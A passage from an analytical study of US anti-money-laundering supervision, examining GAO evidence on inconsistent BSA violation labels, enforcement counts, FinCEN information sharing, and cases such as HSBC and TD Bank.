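The bank regulators also used different words for similar problems. Examiners generally called a breach of the BSA or its regulations a violation and a weakness that broke no rule a deficiency, but they did not agree on when a weak program became a violation. In its 138 files, GAO found at least eight instances, involving 17 institutions, in which examiners gave different labels to what looked like substantially the same problem.

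Several of these cases concerned independent testing. Federal Reserve examiners recorded a deficiency at an institution that had not tested all of its 15 branches in a year and had missed a scheduled audit. FDIC and OTS examiners cited violations at institutions that failed to perform independent testing. GAO did not decide which label was correct, and the cases may have differed in ways the files did not show.

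The agencies' written guidance explains some of the variation:

| Regulator | Guidance to examiners on citing program violations, as GAO described it in 2006 |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | None beyond the law and regulations |
| FDIC | Cite an "apparent violation" if weaknesses are serious, systemic or repeated, but not for an isolated weakness that does little harm to the program |
| OCC | Cite a violation if deficiencies come with aggravating factors, such as highly suspicious activity |
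| OTS | Lists serious problems that may justify a citation, and treats "significant", "material" and "substantive" as synonyms |
| NCUA | Makes no distinction between deficiencies and violations, and sorts significant violations into pervasive, systemic and repeat |

NCUA officials said that a credit union with an adequate practice but no written policy for it would be in violation. A Federal Reserve official said that a bank in the same position would not be, although examiners would tell it to write the policy.

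Bank regulators must issue a cease-and-desist order when a bank fails to maintain a BSA program, so whether an examiner calls a problem a violation or a deficiency can determine the punishment. The OCC revised its guidance in November 2004 to clarify that a violation of its program rule required such an order, after an internal review found that its staff had treated violations inconsistently. An examiner who called the same problem a deficiency could spare the bank a public order, at least until a later examination found the problem uncorrected.

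GAO recommended that FinCEN and the regulators assess whether a uniform classification system was feasible, and the agencies supported the idea. GAO later closed the recommendation as implemented, but its explanation describes only a meeting at which the agencies reviewed one quarter's data on violations and concluded that examiners needed no further guidance. GAO used the same explanation to close a separate recommendation about reviewing data. The explanation is therefore not evidence that the agencies ever considered a uniform system.

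### Why the raw figures cannot rank the agencies

GAO's 2006 report includes figures for each agency in fiscal year 2005. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Regulator | Examinations | Violations | Enforcement actions, formal and informal | Violations per 100 examinations | Actions per 100 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC | 2,525 | 2,576 | 172 | 102 | 7 |
| Federal Reserve | 680 | 97 | 52 | 14 | 8 |
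| NCUA | 4,715 | 4,754 | 1,824 | 101 | 39 |
| OCC | 1,530 | 405 | 42 | 26 | 3 |
| OTS | 722 | 514 | 29 | 71 | 4 |

The FDIC cited about seven times as many violations per examination as the Federal Reserve but took slightly fewer enforcement actions per examination, so which agency looks stricter depends on the measure. NCUA looks strictest on enforcement and the OCC most lenient, but NCUA supervised credit unions while the OCC supervised many of the largest banks. The table does not adjust for the size of the institutions, their risks or the seriousness of what examiners found.

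Differences in what agencies call a violation further distort the figures. Suppose two agencies each examine 100 institutions, and 30 in each group have a sound practice but no written policy. NCUA's approach would produce 30 violations and the Federal Reserve's none, though the institutions behaved identically. When GAO drew its sample, the Federal Reserve could identify only 26 examinations with a BSA violation over four and a half years, while each of the other agencies had more than 600. Federal Reserve officials said all the institutions in its part of the sample were already under formal enforcement. The Federal Reserve may have reserved the word "violation" for serious cases, or its records may have missed the others.

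The five agencies kept poor records of their BSA examinations and the violations they found. In 2004 the Federal Reserve had difficulty telling GAO how many of its examinations since 2000 had included a BSA review, and could not supply the number or nature of the violations. NCUA had collected its data by hand until 2001. In late 2003 the FDIC stopped counting every violation and began counting the banks cited for each type, and the OCC changed how it counted examinations around the same time. GAO concluded that the agencies' data for 2000 to 2004 were not comparable. All five later improved their systems and began sending FinCEN quarterly reports, but each still decided for itself what to call a violation.

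Enforcement counts have a similar weakness. NCUA took 86 percent of the actions in the table. It can settle a minor problem through a written agreement called a Document of Resolution, which counts as informal enforcement, while other examiners often accepted an oral promise from managers, which does not. NCUA's share may be high partly because it prefers to put such promises in writing.

For later years, GAO's 2009 report gives only combined totals for the five agencies. Its figures for 2005 differ slightly from those in the earlier report.

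| Fiscal year | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 10,172 | 10,137 | 9,601 | 9,442 |
| Violations | 8,354 | 10,970 | 8,744 | 6,385 |
| Informal enforcement actions | 2,063 | 6,464 | 5,067 | 3,416 |
| Formal enforcement actions | 74 | 49 | 65 | 37 |

Informal actions tripled in 2006, while violations rose by less than a third. The jump probably reflects a change in how the agencies responded to violations or counted their responses, not just a change in banks' behavior. One regulator thought the new manual had reduced violations by giving banks better guidance, while another thought it had increased them by giving examiners better guidance.

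Comparisons across industries are harder still. In fiscal year 2008 the SEC and the securities SROs took 25 formal actions after 2,595 examinations of brokers, or about one for every 100 examinations, while the bank regulators took about one for every 250. But the SEC has no informal enforcement actions, so in a case that a bank regulator would settle privately, the SEC might either act publicly or accept a letter in which the firm promises to fix the problem.

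### Readiness to punish

Reviews of individual agencies provide better evidence about leniency, because they compare what examiners found with what the agency did about it. In 2003 the Treasury's inspector general found that at 21 of 68 savings associations, OTS had relied on persuasion and managers' assurances but the violations had gone uncorrected, in some cases for years. An internal OCC review in 2005 concluded that stronger action had been warranted at 10 of 36 banks.

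These reviews show that even a single agency can treat similar banks unevenly or too leniently, and merging the agencies would not by itself have fixed that. They do not show which agency was the most lenient, because each review used its own sample and its own test of adequate action.

Some evidence suggests that the agencies read their shared statutory duty differently. An FDIC official told GAO that the agency might not automatically take formal action over a failure in one part of a program if the bank had a good record and was willing to cooperate. Federal Reserve officials said they sometimes entered into written agreements when they could have issued cease-and-desist orders. The OCC's 2004 guidance was stricter on paper, since it treated an order as mandatory once the agency cited a violation of its program rule.

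The agencies also differed in how often they asked FinCEN to consider a penalty. Between 2001 and 2004, the FDIC referred 34 cases, the Federal Reserve eight, the OCC two, and NCUA and OTS one each. An agency that referred few cases was not necessarily lenient, because these regulators can fine banks themselves. But if FinCEN received referrals mainly from one regulator, it had fewer chances to treat similar cases alike.

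In 1994, Congress directed the Treasury to delegate to the regulators its authority to fine banks under the BSA, but the Treasury had still not done so by 2006. FinCEN officials said this was partly because it was hard to write a delegation that would produce consistent and accountable enforcement. They added that cooperation had improved and that they knew of no significant harm from keeping the power at FinCEN.

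The bank regulators addressed their different readings of the cease-and-desist duty in a July 2007 joint statement. It explained when they would issue an order over a BSA program but did not cover fines. NCUA officials told GAO that enforcement had become more consistent as a result, and FDIC officials said banks had a better idea of what to expect. Formal actions fell from 65 in fiscal year 2007 to 37 in 2008, but violations fell too, so the decline does not show whether the agencies became more lenient.

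The four remaining agencies replaced the statement on August 13, 2020, according to Willkie's *US banking agencies issue joint statement updating guidance on enforcement* (2020). In the new version, they clarified that isolated or technical problems generally do not lead to an enforcement action, and explained how they evaluate a failure in one part of a program (NCUA, 2020). The new version also covered the newer rules on customer due diligence. The OCC (2020) told banks that the new statement created no new standards.

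FinCEN issued a separate statement that month with its own list of factors. They include how serious and widespread the conduct was, the business's history, and its cooperation (Money Laundering News, *Regulators Provide Greater Transparency into BSA/AML Enforcement Process*, 2020). FinCEN also said it would base enforcement on violations of law, not on guidance alone.

The joint statements gave the bank regulators a common policy on orders, but the regulators still had to judge whether a program had failed, and the examiners GAO interviewed had disagreed about that. FinCEN's 2026 proposal includes another attempt to set one threshold for action.

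### State and federal ratings of the same bank

A fair test of leniency would have two agencies judge the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) came close to this for general bank safety by comparing state and federal examiners, who take turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule determines who examines the bank, so neither the bank nor the regulators can choose the examiner to suit the bank's condition.

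They studied examinations from 1996 to 2010. Each one produces a CAMELS rating, which summarizes a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Put simply, their main model was:

rating = bank effect + quarter effect + β × federal examiner + error

The bank effect accounts for lasting differences between banks, and the quarter effect accounts for conditions that affect all banks at once. The "federal examiner" term equals 1 when a federal agency leads the examination and 0 when a state does. β is therefore the average change in a bank's rating when a federal examiner takes over from a state one. This includes any effect of the bank behaving differently because of who leads the examination.

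In their April 2013 manuscript, Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners gave banks worse ratings than state examiners did, by about a third of the typical variation in a bank's rating over time. Federal examiners made 62 percent of downgrades and 45 percent of upgrades. The gap was wider for the Federal Reserve than for the FDIC. At the banks they shared with states, the Federal Reserve made 73 percent of downgrades and the FDIC made 60 percent. The gap was widest for the rating of management, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

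State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was higher and where their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. The evidence did not support the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks.

State regulators objected to an earlier draft of the study, arguing that state and federal examiners consult each other throughout, whichever agency leads, so a rating often cannot be attributed to one of them (CSBS 2012). This is a fair criticism of the study's design, but consultation would tend to make the two sets of ratings more alike, so it would be more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

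CSBS also rejected the assumption that harsher ratings are more accurate. The researchers answered that banks failed more often in states with more lenient regulators, and that banks with a larger gap between their state and federal ratings were more likely to get into severe trouble later. This evidence supports their view but is not conclusive, because a weak local economy could both make state examiners more lenient and cause more banks to fail. The researchers' comparison of individual banks makes it less likely that local economies explain the whole pattern.

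The study shows that agencies can apply one set of rules differently even at the same bank, but it measured safety ratings, not AML findings, so it cannot show which agency is more lenient on money laundering. A state examiner might go easy on a struggling bank to protect local lending, but that motive seems weaker when the problem is unreported suspicious transactions. Limited staff and skills could matter more, since a state agency that lacks trained examiners may miss problems of either kind. A state can also be the tougher regulator, as New York was when it acted early against Standard Chartered.

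### Choosing a charter

A bank can influence who examines it for BSA compliance by choosing its charter. The OCC examines banks with a national charter. An insured bank with a state charter is examined by the state's banking department and by either the Federal Reserve, if the bank joins the Federal Reserve System, or the FDIC, if it does not.

Banks have ordinary reasons to choose one charter over another. Small banks tend to choose state charters because applications are simpler and fees are lower, while large banks that want branches in many states tend to choose national charters. JPMorgan Chase switched its lead bank from a national to a state charter and back during the years Agarwal and colleagues studied.

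Some banks have also looked for a more lenient regulator. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the OTS in 2007 after the OCC increased its scrutiny of property appraisals and the Federal Reserve took an unfavorable view of one of Countrywide's loan types. Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to how lenient the state's regulator was compared with federal ones. But banks in their main sample rarely changed charters, and the changes were not related to which agency was examining the bank at the time.

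This evidence concerns lending and financial safety. It makes it plausible that banks switch regulators because of AML supervision, but does not show that they do. A direct test would check whether banks with recent, serious BSA findings changed charters more often than similar banks without them. Researchers would also need to separate BSA findings from other problems, because a badly run bank may have several reasons to want a new regulator.

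Switching agencies would protect a bank less than it might seem. The new agency's examiners would use the same manual, the agency would have the same duty to issue orders, and FinCEN could still impose a penalty. The bank would benefit mainly if the new agency were more willing to call a problem a deficiency or to accept a promise to fix it.

### When different treatment is justified

The regulators mainly told GAO that institutions differ and should be treated differently. An OCC official said that no two institutions were alike and that the rule was not meant to be "one size fits all". Credit unions, for example, do not operate correspondent accounts for foreign banks, so NCUA left those accounts out of its agency-wide training on the 2005 manual. NCUA officials also thought flexibility in classifying problems was more important than uniform terms.

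This is a good argument for writing different rules for different industries and for examining risky businesses more closely. It can also justify different punishments. A missed report may deserve a stronger response at a bank that handles large foreign transfers than at a small bank with only local customers. A bank that found and fixed its own mistake may deserve a milder response.

The argument is much weaker for labels. OCC officials said that a bank's risks and its commitment to fixing a problem could affect whether an examiner cited a violation. Those are sensible reasons to respond differently, but they don't change whether the bank broke the rule. The agencies could record the same failure under the same name and still treat it more leniently at a low-risk bank. FinCEN could then see how often each kind of failure occurred and how each agency responded.

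## What the agencies could see and tell one another

FinCEN leaves nearly all examinations to other agencies, so it usually learns of a weak AML program from the agency that found it. Examiners in turn depend on FinCEN for the reports that businesses file. FinCEN, the examiners and the businesses all rely on investigators to tell them which reports helped to catch a criminal.

Much of the evidence about findings and reports comes from a GAO audit done for a Senate subcommittee from October 2007 to February 2009. GAO read the agencies' agreements and FinCEN's case records, and interviewed officials at the federal agencies and at selected state agencies and SROs. It also interviewed 8 securities firms, 2 futures firms and 20 depository institutions, the last group consisting of the 5 that filed the most SARs in 2007 and 15 picked at random from small, medium and large filers. A trade association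 arranged the interviews with securities firms. The audit is strong evidence of which agreements existed and who had access to what, but interviews with 30 firms cannot establish how common their experiences were.

### Examination findings sent to FinCEN

The Treasury's delegation regulation requires the agencies to report periodically to FinCEN but lets FinCEN's director decide what the reports contain. FinCEN and the five bank regulators agreed on the details in the U.S. Treasury's *Memorandum of Understanding* in September 2004, after a scandal at Riggs Bank in which the OCC said it had waited more than a year to coordinate a penalty with FinCEN. FinCEN's director, William Fox, told an industry audience that in the previous 11 months FinCEN had taken its role as administrator of the Bank Secrecy Act seriously, "maybe for the first time".

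Each regulator sends FinCEN an annual description of its examination program, including staffing, training and how far it relies on the states. Every quarter it also sends totals of examinations, institutions cited, violations by type and enforcement actions. These totals mostly do not identify individual banks.

The regulator must identify a bank when it finds a "significant BSA violation or deficiency". The agencies defined this to include:

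- a systemic or pervasive weakness in the bank's BSA program
- systemic or pervasive failures to file reports or keep records
- a failure to respond to warnings about such problems, or a continuing history of them, even if the new problems differ from the old ones
- a single violation that is more than technical and either shows willful or reckless disregard for the act or creates a substantial risk of money laundering or terrorist financing within the bank.

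The regulator must notify FinCEN within 30 days of citing the bank in writing. It must also send the relevant parts of the examination report, and tell FinCEN about any public enforcement action before announcing it. FinCEN may request the BSA parts of any other examination report, which the regulator must supply within 15 days. If FinCEN decides that a penalty may be warranted, it must tell the regulator within 30 days, but neither agency needs the other's permission to act.

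Because the definition covers deficiencies as well as violations, a regulator can't avoid notifying FinCEN by calling a violation a deficiency. The regulator still has to judge whether a problem is "systemic", a word the agencies left undefined. The quarterly totals count only what each agency calls a violation, so they reflect the inconsistencies that GAO found in the agencies' labels.

FinCEN told GAO that the bank regulators had made good-faith efforts to comply and had sent their reports on time. The agreement led the FDIC to standardize how it collected BSA data. Federal Reserve officials said that whenever they had imposed a BSA-related fine since 2004, FinCEN had imposed one at the same time.

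FinCEN reached similar agreements with the IRS in April 2005 and the SEC in December 2006. It also drew up a template for state agencies that includes a request for annual information on their BSA examinations (FinCEN 2005).

The CFTC, which oversees the futures industry, waited longest for an agreement with FinCEN. It approached FinCEN in the fall of 2004, but the two did not sign an agreement until January 2009, and each acknowledged causing some of the delay. In the meantime, the CFTC did not compile statistics on BSA examinations, and its SROs did not give FinCEN their examination procedures. The National Futures Association (NFA), the main futures SRO, found BSA deficiencies in 62 percent of its examinations from 2005 to 2007, but FinCEN had no regular way to see that figure or compare it with figures from other industries. No legal obstacle seems to have prevented an earlier agreement,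 since FinCEN had already reached agreements with the other federal regulators.

### Confidential supervisory information

Examination reports and related records are confidential supervisory information, which regulators and banks may not freely disclose. A bank is more likely to be candid with its examiners if competitors and opponents in lawsuits cannot read what it tells them. Publishing a bank's weakness could also alarm depositors or show criminals where to launder money. Regulators can claim a legal privilege to resist demands for these records in court, and the 2004 agreement preserves that right.

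Under the agreement, each regulator still owns the information it gives FinCEN. FinCEN may use that information in investigations and, after notifying the regulator, as a basis for findings in an enforcement order. Confidentiality therefore does not prevent FinCEN from penalizing a bank.

The agreement restricts what FinCEN can pass on. Suppose the OCC reports to FinCEN that a national bank has a faulty monitoring system, and the bank's sister company, a securities broker, uses the same system. The agreement does not require the OCC to tell the SEC. If the SEC asked FinCEN for the OCC's findings, FinCEN would generally need the OCC's written approval to share them. FinCEN itself needs a state agency's approval to see information which that agency holds jointly with a federal agency, though the federal agencies promised to seek that approval in advance.

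These are good reasons to keep examination findings from the public, but weaker reasons to keep them from another supervisor bound by the same secrecy. Needing approval can also delay a warning even when nobody objects to giving it.

### How long FinCEN took over a referral

In 2006 FinCEN replaced its paper records of referrals with an electronic system. FinCEN's compliance office first considers how serious, widespread and deliberate a violation was. It can then close the case, write to the business or present the case to an internal committee. The committee decides whether to send the case to the enforcement office, which can seek a penalty. FinCEN estimated that about 6 percent of referrals reached the enforcement office.

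| Fiscal year | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals from agencies | 242 | 220 | 225 |
| Reports by businesses about themselves | 26 | 21 | 50 |
| Cases the compliance office closed | 241 | 248 | 265 |
| Average days in the compliance office | 198 | 275 | 208 |
| Cases the enforcement office closed | 13 | 18 | 17 |
| Average days in the enforcement office | 349 | 433 | 277 |

A case that took the average time in both offices in 2008 would have lasted 485 days, or about 16 months. The actual wait could have been longer, because FinCEN left out some of the time that cases spent on hold. With that time included, the compliance average for 2008 was 235 days. The enforcement averages for 2006 and 2007 include older cases that enforcement staff had to build themselves, work that the compliance office now does, so part of the apparent improvement in 2008 reflects a change in who did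 the work.

FinCEN gave its compliance staff 60 days to make an initial assessment of a referral but set no deadline for a final decision. It said decisions were delayed when referrals were incomplete or when law enforcement asked it to wait for a criminal investigation. These delays mattered more for referrals from the IRS because, unlike a bank regulator, it could not punish violations itself while it waited.

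More recent evidence suggests that bank regulators' findings do reach FinCEN. In 2020 GAO reported, using FinCEN's data, that the regulators had cited about 23 percent of their banks for BSA violations each year in fiscal years 2015 to 2018. *Audit of the NCUA's Bank Secrecy Act Program* (2024), by the credit union regulator's inspector general, examined whether NCUA properly referred significant violations. It concluded that NCUA was meeting this objective and the four others it reviewed, according to regreport.info's *OIG makes 4 recommendations for improving NCUA's BSA program* (2024). The audit also recommended that NCUA clarify its reporting requirements and meet FinCEN every year to discuss their agreement, whose 2004 text already required annual meetings.

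### Business reports that examiners could not search

An examiner who can see a firm's SARs and cash reports before a visit can decide which parts of the business to test and check whether the firm filed the reports it says it filed. FinCEN controls access to the database. An agency applies in writing, and if FinCEN decides the agency needs the data, the two sign an agreement setting the conditions of access.

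GAO found in 2009 that access varied widely:

| Agency | Access to BSA reports in early 2009 |
|---|---|
| IRS | Stored all the reports |
| Bank regulators | Could search reports from banks and credit unions |
| OCC | Also received a monthly disc of SARs from its banks |
| SEC | Could search directly, and reviewed 100 to 150 SARs a day |
| CFTC | Made individual requests to FinCEN until it signed an access agreement in January 2009 |
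| FINRA and the futures SROs | No direct access |
| State agencies | Some had direct access and others did not |

The gap was most striking at FINRA, which conducted almost 90 percent of broker-dealer examinations. It completed more than 2,000 BSA examinations in fiscal year 2008 but had to request SARs through FinCEN or the SEC. FINRA officials said that requesting every SAR from each firm under examination would strain the SEC's resources. They requested SARs from FinCEN mainly when they suspected that a firm had not filed all the reports it said it had, and they often had to wait for the answer.

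Bank regulators had a narrower problem. If a money transmitter filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) about a bank's customer, the bank's federal examiner could not see it. The examiner could check the bank's own reports but might not learn that another business had noticed something the bank had missed.

GAO concluded that the lack of direct access made it harder for agencies to plan examinations and assign staff to the riskiest firms. It did not identify a laundering case that an agency missed for this reason, so the harm is plausible but has not been measured.

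Access widened after the audit. GAO recorded that by September 2013 FinCEN had signed eight new agreements with state agencies and expanded 12 others. FinCEN was negotiating five more and expected them to bring its coverage to 80 percent of the state agencies that examine for BSA compliance. A new search system, FinCEN Query, opened in the fall of 2012. FinCEN was also completing an agreement with FINRA, 11 years after FINRA said work on one had begun.

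The regulators also gained a private forum, which GAO had found they lacked. From April 2009, the bank regulators and FinCEN invited the IRS, SEC and CFTC to a quarterly working group meeting. The SEC asked the group to include FINRA. The CFTC opposed including the futures SROs, partly because participants had discussed details of particular SARs at earlier meetings.

### Confidentiality, privacy and security

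SARs are confidential because a suspect who learns of one can move the money or destroy evidence, and might retaliate against the employee who filed it. The CFTC said it knew of no way under the BSA to enforce that confidentiality against an SRO. FinCEN was also cautious because SROs are private bodies. It followed the CFTC's advice and decided not to pursue an access agreement with the NFA.

This concern justified putting conditions on access more than it justified going years without an agreement. FINRA could already obtain SARs on request, so its private status did not completely bar it from seeing them. A direct login would expose many more reports than individual requests do, but FinCEN could limit searches to the firms FINRA was examining, log each search and withdraw access after a breach. It is less clear how anyone could punish an SRO employee who leaked a report.

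Privacy is another reason to limit access to the reports. They contain information about people who may have done nothing wrong, and a SAR records only a suspicion. Looser access would affect far more people than investigators eventually charge. The Privacy Act requires federal agencies to tell the public how they share records about individuals.

Data security concerns apply to FinCEN as well as to the agencies that want access to its data. Route Fifty's *Audit finds holes in security of government systems protecting financial data* (2009) reported a separate GAO finding that FinCEN had not adequately documented or implemented some security controls. The intrusion that FinCEN disclosed in November 2026 also involved its own systems. Refusing access to a state examiner removes one possible source of leaks but does not protect the central database.

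### Who has access now

Recent audits by the Treasury's Office of Inspector General (OIG) describe a database that was open to many people and sometimes had weak controls. About 14,000 users at some 450 outside agencies could search it directly. In 2019, 11 agencies received bulk data, which are copies of whole sets of reports that they could load into their own systems. They gave about 35,000 users access to those copies.

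Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found that the OCC had received bulk data for more than 10 years without a written agreement. FinCEN cut off that access in 2022. FinCEN had therefore been less cautious with the OCC than with SROs. FINRA was waiting for an agreement just to search the data while the OCC was receiving copies of it.

FinCEN also had no record of why it started offering bulk data and had not reassessed whether the agencies still needed it, although its policy required a review at least every five years. Its public privacy notice, last updated in 2014, did not clearly mention bulk sharing. In September 2019, FinCEN still relied on 32 access agreements signed before 2001, and its lists of agencies with bulk access were inconsistent.

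Two earlier audits looked at other controls. One of them, Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2023), examined how FinCEN suppressed sensitive records. According to the House Financial Services Committee, FinCEN did not always follow its suppression procedures on time or ensure that other agencies promptly removed the records from their copies of the data.

Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2024) tested 104 active accounts, a sample that cannot represent all users. All of those users' agencies had agreements with FinCEN, and everyone who had searched the database in the test period had completed the required training. But FinCEN could not show that agencies told it when they removed a user for reasons such as improper searches. FinCEN also did not require agencies to record whether users had passed background checks.

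These findings mainly describe practices from 2016 to 2020. FinCEN agreed to every recommendation in the 2024 and 2026 audits, and by February 2026 it said it had updated more than 70 percent of its access agreements. The auditors did not test whether access improved examinations, so the number of users shows only that many agencies can see the reports.

FinCEN's newer database of who owns companies has had less use. GAO (2026) found that searches by six federal law enforcement agencies fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low through March 2026. FinCEN blamed lawsuits, program changes and its March 2025 rule exempting about 99 percent of the businesses that previously had to report their owners. Access agreements help investigators little if the database holds few records they need.

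### Feedback on whether reports were useful

Filers send FinCEN about 88,000 BSA reports a day. A bank that knew which of its SARs had helped an investigation could look for similar activity and spend less time on reports that nobody needed. Examiners could use the same information to judge whether a bank's monitoring was finding the right activity.

The 2004 agreement required FinCEN to give bank regulators analysis of compliance problems and laundering trends, and a quarterly summary of their examination data. In GAO's 2009 audit, some regulators said the summaries were of little use because they mostly repeated figures the regulators had supplied. They wanted analysis that would help them plan examinations. FinCEN also produced 42 reports on particular institutions or individuals at regulators' request between October 2006 and June 2008. From its own 2008 survey, FinCEN calculated that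 64 percent of agencies with information-sharing agreements found the exchange valuable for improving consistency and compliance.

In 2019 GAO reviewed feedback to businesses. It interviewed FinCEN, the regulators, six law enforcement agencies and seven industry associations. GAO found that FinCEN and some law enforcement agencies had useful measures but did not share them regularly. One agency published annual figures on BSA reports that led to investigations and indictments, while FinCEN mostly released such information irregularly, such as in speeches. FinCEN began giving feedback to individual institutions in 2017, but only a few received it.

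GAO made four recommendations to FinCEN and has since closed all of them as implemented. What happened in each case was more limited than that label suggests:

| GAO's 2019 recommendation | What GAO recorded when it closed the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Consider including the main futures SRO more consistently in FinCEN's advisory group, and adding the main industry association | The SRO received three-year terms in 2018 and 2021, but FinCEN rejected the association's 2021 application |
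| Explore direct database access for the NFA | FinCEN explained what a request should contain, and the NFA applied in December 2020 |
| Review ways to publish data on the usefulness of reports more consistently | FinCEN completed a study, and Congress required the Justice Department to produce annual statistics |
| Review ways for law enforcement to give regular feedback to individual institutions | FinCEN reviewed its options, improved existing methods and planned a liaison office |

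FinCEN had disagreed with the first two recommendations. The record of the second one's closure shows an application for access but no decision to grant it. The third moved to the Justice Department under the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which also required FinCEN to give businesses more feedback.

Even after that transfer, GAO found in 2022 that law enforcement agencies largely did not collect data on how they used BSA reports or how the reports affected cases, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). As a result, the Justice Department's new statistical report lacked key figures. GAO recommended that the department include BSA data in its data strategy and involve its statisticians in designing the report.

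Confidentiality explains only part of the lack of feedback. An agency may have to stay silent about an open investigation, but it could count how many closed cases used a SAR. Counting takes staff time and mostly benefits banks and regulators, so investigators have little reason to do it. A SAR may also contribute to a case years later, or only confirm what investigators already knew, which makes its value hard to measure.

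GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that businesses still wanted more information about priority threats and more advice on writing useful suspicious activity reports. Its 46 interviewees came from financial institutions and industry associations that GAO selected by judgment, so they do not represent the whole industry. FinCEN's annual surveys of law enforcement were a poor substitute for data on results, because only 2 to 10 percent of recipients responded between 2018 and 2022 and FinCEN did not check whether respondents differed from nonrespondents.

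GAO also found no complete federal data on the outcomes of illicit finance investigations, because each agency tracked its own cases. It recommended that the Justice Department work with other agencies on a common method for counting them, and the department agreed.

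## Whether the division of supervision caused the failures

Anti-money-laundering supervision in the United States has had gaps in coverage, uneven standards and poor information sharing, and criminals have laundered large sums despite it. Critics often conclude that dividing the work among so many agencies was the cause. Their argument has four steps:

1. Congress and the Treasury divided the duty to check compliance among many agencies.
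2. The division left some businesses without a rule or an examiner, and kept agencies from telling one another what they knew.
3. These gaps and silences let money laundering continue.
4. A single supervisor would have stopped more of it.

Each step needs its own evidence, because the first could be true and the last false. For any failure, it helps to imagine the same staff, budget and legal powers inside one agency. If the failure would probably have happened anyway, the division did not cause it.

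### Division by industry and division by function

Congress and the Treasury divided anti-money-laundering supervision in two ways. For banks, brokers and futures firms, they divided it mostly by industry. A national bank, for example, has one main federal examiner, the OCC, which can examine its AML program, order changes and impose a fine. For casinos, money transmitters and the other businesses that the IRS examines, they divided it by function, so the IRS finds violations and another agency decides whether to punish them.

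Division by function leads to failure more directly. If the IRS had been able to fine businesses under the BSA, it could have penalized repeat violations rather than only sending another letter. But a merged agency with the same few hundred staff would not have visited the businesses any more often.

Dividing supervision by industry explains some gaps better than others. A single supervisor writing one program rule for every bank would have had little reason to leave out banks without a federal regulator, though FinCEN could have closed that gap itself much sooner. The division explains the gap for investment advisers less well, because FinCEN could delay their program rule on its own authority, and a single supervisor could have done the same.

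Merging the agencies would also have removed the need for some agreements, such as the one FinCEN and the CFTC took more than four years to sign. But it would not have prevented the long delays to referrals inside the IRS.

### How much laundering the gaps allowed

The link between these gaps and laundering is the least documented part of the argument. The best evidence concerns banks that were not covered by an anti-money-laundering program rule. Law enforcement agencies knew of criminals exploiting that gap, but FinCEN did not publish the amounts involved.

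The best-documented large sums went through banks that were subject to anti-money-laundering rules, had an examiner, and had a regulator that could fine them. The Justice Department said in 2012 that drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through HSBC's main U.S. bank. In 2024 it said that three money-laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through TD Bank.

This comparison probably understates the harm done by gaps, because businesses that do not have to file SARs leave investigators fewer records to follow. The evidence therefore does not establish how much laundering the gaps allowed, and the amount may not have been small.

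### HSBC USA and TD Bank

A Senate subcommittee found in 2012 that OCC examiners had long known HSBC's main U.S. bank had weak AML controls, but for six years could not persuade senior OCC officials to approve an enforcement action, according to American Banker's *Senators to issue stinging report on HSBC's AML controls*. The subcommittee also found that the OCC took strong action only after it learned of two law enforcement investigations, according to Fox Business' *Regulator Let HSBC Woes 'Fester'*. The OCC's October 2010 cease-and-desist order cited problems that included a failure to monitor $60 trillion in wire transfers and account activity, according to Senator Carl Levin's opening statement, *U.S. Vulnerabilities to Money Laundering, Drugs, and Terrorist Financing*.

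The OCC also supervised TD Bank's U.S. operation, and had acted against it with FinCEN in 2013 over unfiled SARs. The Justice Department found that the bank's AML program was inadequate from January 2014 to October 2023, ABA Banking Journal reported. Executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", which meant that budgets, including the AML budget, were not supposed to grow. The bank grew rapidly from 2014 to 2022 without substantially updating its transaction monitoring. FinCEN found that the bank knew its program lacked adequate resources (quoted in NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog). In October 2024 FinCEN fined the bank $1.3 billion, and the OCC (2024) fined it $450 million and restricted its growth.

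The regulator had the authority to act in both cases. At HSBC, the breakdown came between examiners and their superiors, so slow escalation explains the failure better than divided supervision does, and deference to a large bank may have contributed. When the OCC finally acted, it followed its own unusual practice of lowering the bank's consumer compliance rating for AML weaknesses, whereas other regulators traditionally lowered a safety and soundness rating. Thomas Curry, who had become Comptroller less than four months earlier, acknowledged in *Statement of Thomas J. Curry* (2012) that the subcommittee's staff had identified "important concerns" about the OCC's oversight.

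The best-documented explanation for the failures at TD is the bank's own refusal to spend money. The OCC's part is less clear. Campbell's *TD money-laundering scandal puts supervision back under the microscope* reports that Karen Petrou, who runs the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics, said FinCEN's order described red flags that examiners should have detected years earlier. But red flags are easier to recognize once investigators have put them in order, and the public record contains little about what the OCC's examiners saw at the time.

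Division may still have made matters worse at HSBC. FinCEN relies on the OCC to report serious problems at national banks. If the OCC officials who would not approve action also avoided calling the problems significant, FinCEN might not have learned that action was needed. Merging the two agencies might not have helped, though, because FinCEN's staff might then have worked for the same officials.

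In a more recent case, Bank of America admitted in October 2026 that it had willfully violated the BSA and failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions Penalties* (2026). FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty and credited the OCC's $750 million fine toward it, as MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* reported. The agencies coordinated the punishment closely, and the bank's main regulator, the OCC, again had full powers. But the OCC supervises many of the largest banks, so the largest failures would tend to occur under it even if it supervised them well.

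### Single supervisors in Australia and Canada

Australia has one AML supervisor, AUSTRAC, which examines banks itself. It also receives businesses' reports directly, a job FinCEN does in the United States. Two of Australia's largest banks still broke the rules on a large scale for years.

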